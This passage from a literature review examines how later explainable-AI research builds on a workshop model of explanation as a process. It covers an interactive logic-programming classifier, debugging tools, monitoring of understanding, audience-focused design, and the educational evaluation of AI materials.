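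The study's participants never saw a verification block, so their opinions don't even show how people react to one, for instance whether developers find it patronizing or novices find it reassuring.

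## Later citations and other process accounts

Three papers that cite the workshop paper used it in very different ways. The explAIner paper included the whole model in a larger framework. Sperrle and colleagues borrowed one concept, explanation strategies, for their review. Both papers share authors with the workshop paper.

Researchers at the University of Bamberg, who were not among the workshop paper's authors, also cited it. *Explanation as a process*, by Finzel, Tafler and colleagues (2021), refers to it twice in the introduction, once in passing alongside two other works to support combining explanation strategies with forms such as text, images and audio. Finzel and colleagues list inductive, deductive and contrastive strategies (contrastive ones explain why one thing happened instead of another). Sperrle and colleagues had credited the workshop paper with abductive explanation and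 did not list contrastive, so Finzel and colleagues probably took their list partly from elsewhere.

In their other, more important reference, Finzel and colleagues cite the workshop paper alone for the point that people need different depths and types of information, depending on their expertise and how far they are in the process. The Bamberg system is built around this idea, but Finzel and colleagues do not use the model's building blocks, phases or verification.

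None of the three papers describes an explanation process built from all the model's parts and tested for its effect on understanding.

### A classifier that answers follow-up questions

Finzel and colleagues use inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules from examples and background knowledge. Their demonstration program learns when one living being would "track down" another. It starts with 16 examples and a network of facts, such as that a rabbit is a mammal. In one example, a rabbit called Bobby tracks down a dandelion, and in another, the dandelion does not track down Bobby. The program learns two rules from these facts and examples: carnivores track down herbivores, and herbivores track down plants.

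Users can then ask for three levels of explanation:

- **Global:** What does "tracks down" mean? The program answers with the rules.
- **Local:** Why does Bella track down Bobby? Because Bella is a carnivore and Bobby is a herbivore.
- **Drill-down:** Why is Bobby a herbivore? The user can keep asking for reasons until the program reaches a basic fact, and can then request a picture.

The drill-down works because each level has the same logical form. Let *M* be the learned rules and *T* the background knowledge. A local explanation of a statement *q* is a rule *C* with particular names filled in (written *Cθ*), where

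*q* = head(*Cθ*) and *M* ∪ *T* ⊨ body(*Cθ*).

The rule's conclusion is *q*, and all its conditions follow from what the program has learned or been given. To drill down, the program takes one of those conditions as the new *q* and repeats the step until it reaches a fact, which has no conditions.

Each answer resembles one of the workshop model's building blocks, with text or a picture as its medium. But the user creates the pathway by asking questions and can return to an earlier answer, so nobody has to plan the order in advance. The answers also come from the proof the program used to classify the example, so they are more faithful than LIME's lists, which only approximate the black box.

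The method can explain only why an example belongs to a class, because otherwise there is no proof to explore. The program decides that the dandelion does not track down Bobby because it cannot prove that it does. If a lender used the method to learn who gets a loan, a refused applicant would have no proof to explore. To explain refusals, the lender would have to teach the program rules for them as well.

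Leaving the questions to the user also assumes that people know what they have not understood, but the interviewees in the study by Xuan and colleagues often did not know. People like them might stop asking too early, and the Bamberg program has no check to reveal this.

Finzel and colleagues built a proof of concept and were still preparing a user study. They also planned a medical application that would assess pain and emotions from facial expressions. They cite an experiment by Thaler and Schmid in which people made better decisions and trusted a system more when they had both visual and verbal explanations. That result supports combining mediums but provides little evidence about the value of drilling down.

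### Spinner's later systems

In Konstanz, Spinner's work moved from explaining models toward repairing them. *iNNspector* (Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady, 2024) presents a system for debugging neural networks, which developers can use to track experiments and inspect data at every level from several models down to a single neuron. One reason for the change, according to Spinner's thesis, is that a developer cannot tell from an explanation of a single case how the model will behave on new data.

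The thesis also covers generAItor, a system for language models. Many such models can generate text by beam search, which keeps several promising continuations and extends the best of them. Ordinary interfaces show only the final text, but generAItor displays the search as a tree, so users can see the alternatives and the model's uncertainty, and then adapt its output.

Both systems continue explAIner's effort to give people a structured way to examine a model. They do not appear to keep the workshop paper's sequence of explaining something and then checking whether the recipient has understood it. Their users mainly want to find out what a model is doing and change it.

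### Does a test make the explainee active?

A user of the Bamberg program decides what to ask, but the program gathers no information about the user. Rohlfing and colleagues wanted a more mutual process. In their 2021 framework, the explainer and explainee construct an explanation together. The explainer watches for signs of understanding (monitoring) and adjusts the help accordingly (scaffolding), while the explainee guides the explainer with questions, nods and puzzled looks. *Towards a BFO-based Ontology of Understanding in Explanatory Interactions*, by Booshehri, Buschmeier and Cimiano, builds on this framework.

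Rohlfing and colleagues criticize XAI research for treating the explainee as passive. In their view, personalizing an explanation doesn't solve this if a designer assesses the person's needs in advance and never revises that assessment. Even what needs explaining can change during the conversation. In one of their examples, an algorithm gives a job-seeker an unusual training recommendation. The job-seeker might want a justification in order to challenge the advice, or guidance on what to do next, and it is hard to know which beforehand.

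A verification block addresses part of this criticism. On an iterative pathway, the applicant's wrong answer changes what the lender explains next, so the applicant influences the process. But the lender still decides what to ask, when to ask it and what counts as passing. If the applicant stops wondering why the lender refused the loan and starts wondering whether the record of missed payments is correct, they could pass the test on the formula and still leave without the information they needed.

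A check at the end of a phase may also come too late for someone who got lost in the first block. Clark and Krych found in 2004 that pairs who could not monitor each other during a joint task made eight times as many errors as pairs who could. This is good evidence that continuous monitoring helps people coordinate, although the task did not involve explaining an AI system.

Monitoring can also mislead. Booshehri and colleagues treat understanding as a private mental process. Other people see only "understanding displays", such as a nod, an "mm-hm" or a relevant question. An applicant who has confidently misread the bars may nod throughout and appear to understand.

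Booshehri and colleagues also count responses to an explainer's test questions as possible displays. On this view, verification is a form of monitoring in which the lender asks for a more informative display than a nod. A good process would probably let the applicant change the subject and use short checks throughout, because leaving verification until the end would lose much of the benefit. The workshop model's iterative pathways seem flexible enough for that.

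### Studying how people explain

Booshehri and colleagues set out to define these ideas precisely enough for computers to use. They work within Basic Formal Ontology, a standard scheme for classifying what exists. They class an explanation as a process, which means it unfolds in phases and never exists as a whole at any one moment. They also class understanding as a process, with several dimensions that can develop at different speeds.

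To illustrate this, they draw six curves, one for each level of Bloom's taxonomy, a widely used classification of learning goals. Each curve has the form

*y* = 0.5 + log*ₘ*(*t* + 2) × (1 + 0.1 sin(*n*π*t*/10)),

where *t* is time, and *m* and *n* depend on the level. For knowledge, the lowest level, *m* is 2 and *n* is 0, so *y* rises from 1.5 to about 4.1 over ten units of time. For evaluation, the highest, *m* is 13 and *n* is 10, and *y* rises only from about 0.8 to 1.5. Booshehri and colleagues chose the formula for illustration, so these numbers are not measurements of anyone's learning. But if understanding does develop this unevenly, that is another reason not to rely on a single verification question.

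The ontology paper reports no experiment. A related paper, *Modeling Explanations as Processes* (Booshehri, Buschmeier and colleagues, 2024), is more useful for evidence about real explanations. It analyzes a collection of explanatory dialogues from the magazine *WIRED* and labels what the speakers did as "explanatory moves", such as acknowledging a point or signaling that something is unclear.

Booshehri and colleagues then represented each speaker as a vector, a list of numbers with one position for each kind of move. In an invented example with only three kinds of move, someone who asked six questions, acknowledged two points and raised no objections might be (6, 2, 0), while someone who asked one question, acknowledged seven points and raised three objections would be (1, 7, 3). They discuss using such vectors to predict how much an explainee already knows and to compare explainees with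 explainers. They also look for recurring patterns in the order of moves.

The dialogue analysis complements the workshop model. El-Assady and colleagues offer parts for designing an explanation, and dialogue analysis can be used to find which sequences people already use. A designer could then base a pathway on those sequences instead of guessing. In *Structures Underlying Explanations*, a forthcoming book chapter, Jimenez, Vollmer and Wachsmuth likewise describe recurring structures of interaction and the goals behind them, beginning with the smallest units.

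Copying such patterns calls for caution because a sequence can be common without being effective, so researchers would still need to measure what the explainees learned. A conversation published in a magazine may also differ a lot from one between a lender and somebody who has just been refused a loan.

### Deciding who gets an explanation

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) starts with deciding who the explanation is for, which someone has usually done before a designer arranges building blocks. It uses "process" to mean the work a designer does before delivering an explanation, whereas the workshop model's process is mainly what the recipient goes through.

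Dhar and colleagues ask who needs the explanation, what it should cover and how to deliver it. They distinguish developers, operators who use a model's output in their work, validators such as auditors, and subjects whom the decision affects. In choosing the content, they consider practical matters that the workshop abstract does not mention, such as how much access the designer has to the model and how much computing the explanation needs. For delivery, they consider numbers, pictures, text and interactive tools.

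Dhar and colleagues work through an imagined hospital whose model predicts whether patients with chronic heart failure will return within 30 days. The explanation is for a busy clinician, and the hospital has little money for explanation tools. They choose SHAP, which divides a prediction into contributions from individual features, and suggest showing the results as a ranked bar chart.

They then criticize their own choices. Designing for the clinician can leave out the patient, who has the most at stake. A feature such as access to medication may also reflect poverty, but the chart would show it as just another medical factor. These points usefully extend the workshop model, because a clear, well-tested sequence of blocks can still serve the wrong person.

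But no clinician used the chart, and the design has no step to check how clinicians would read it. This is a gap because a clinician could misread the contributions, as some of Xuan and colleagues' interviewees did, and try to lower a patient's risk by changing the wrong thing. Dhar and colleagues warn that users can believe they understand an explanation when they don't, but their remedy is to choose the format carefully.

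### Explanations that make sense to the user

Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Generative AI for Human Understanding*, would have language models do more of the explaining. They propose "Explanatory AI", which would explain why a recommendation makes sense in the user's situation and adapt through dialogue. They describe ordinary XAI as explaining how the model reached its output. They interviewed and observed six nursing staff in German home care, interviewed six AI experts, and combined the results with earlier theory to write ten design principles.

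This study provides evidence about what some users want from explanations, but it does not test whether explanations designed this way improve understanding. Meske and colleagues note that good teachers use analogies, step-by-step causal stories and comprehension checks, a combination similar to the workshop model's strategies, pathways and verification. A language model could make such a process much more flexible, because it can write a new explanation or question after each answer.

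The proposal also brings back the problem of persuasive but false explanations. Meske and colleagues would, where appropriate, prioritize contextual plausibility over strict agreement with the algorithm. This departs from the workshop paper's definition of XAI, which concerns the model's actual operations. For example, a language model might tell the loan applicant that missed payments suggest an unstable income. This explanation is plausible, but the lender's formula doesn't include stability, so an applicant who believed it might look for a steadier job at the same salary without changing their score.

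Meske and colleagues intend Explanatory AI to complement XAI. In one of their examples, a loan officer uses feature scores for regulatory compliance and Explanatory AI to explain decisions to applicants. Giving the two audiences different explanations could work if the applicant's version stays technically correct, as didactic reduction requires. Otherwise, only the regulator would get a faithful explanation, while the applicant would get a comforting one. Dhar and colleagues warn about this kind of inequality.

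### Explaining AI as a teaching problem

Pedagogy was one of the workshop paper's six source fields. In 2026, two computing educators, Issa and Romeike, approached explainability from pedagogy in *A Computing Education Perspective on AI Explainability*. They define understandability as a user's ability to form accurate and meaningful mental models of a system, and argue that teachers can use structured materials to help users form such models.

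Their framework has four components: short lessons on the AI techniques involved, a map of the system's modules, an overview of how data moves through it, and cards about its limits and ethical issues. They cover the whole system, including what happens to users' data, while most of the methods discussed so far explain one decision or one model. A designer could treat each component as a phase and divide it into building blocks.

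Issa and Romeike tried the materials in a university course with about 200 students, who used an AI tool that gives feedback on reflective writing. They surveyed students before and after, and report a sample of 18. The share who would use such a tool to reflect on their classroom experience rose from 45.5 to 66.7 percent. Worry that AI could limit or misdirect human autonomy fell from 60 to 38.9 percent, but worry about privacy rose from 60 to 75 percent. Issa and Romeike suggest the materials reduced irrational fears and drew attention to legitimate risks.

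That is possible, and an explanation is useful if it makes people more worried about a real risk. But the survey had no comparison group, and the students had both studied the materials and used the tool. Some of the change may also come from different students answering. One of the "before" figures is 64.1 percent, which cannot be a share of 18 people or fewer, so the earlier group was apparently larger.

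The published survey items cover attitudes, such as fears and willingness to use AI. None tests whether students could trace their data through the system or predict what it would do with a new piece of writing. Measuring understandability as the researchers define it would require such a test.
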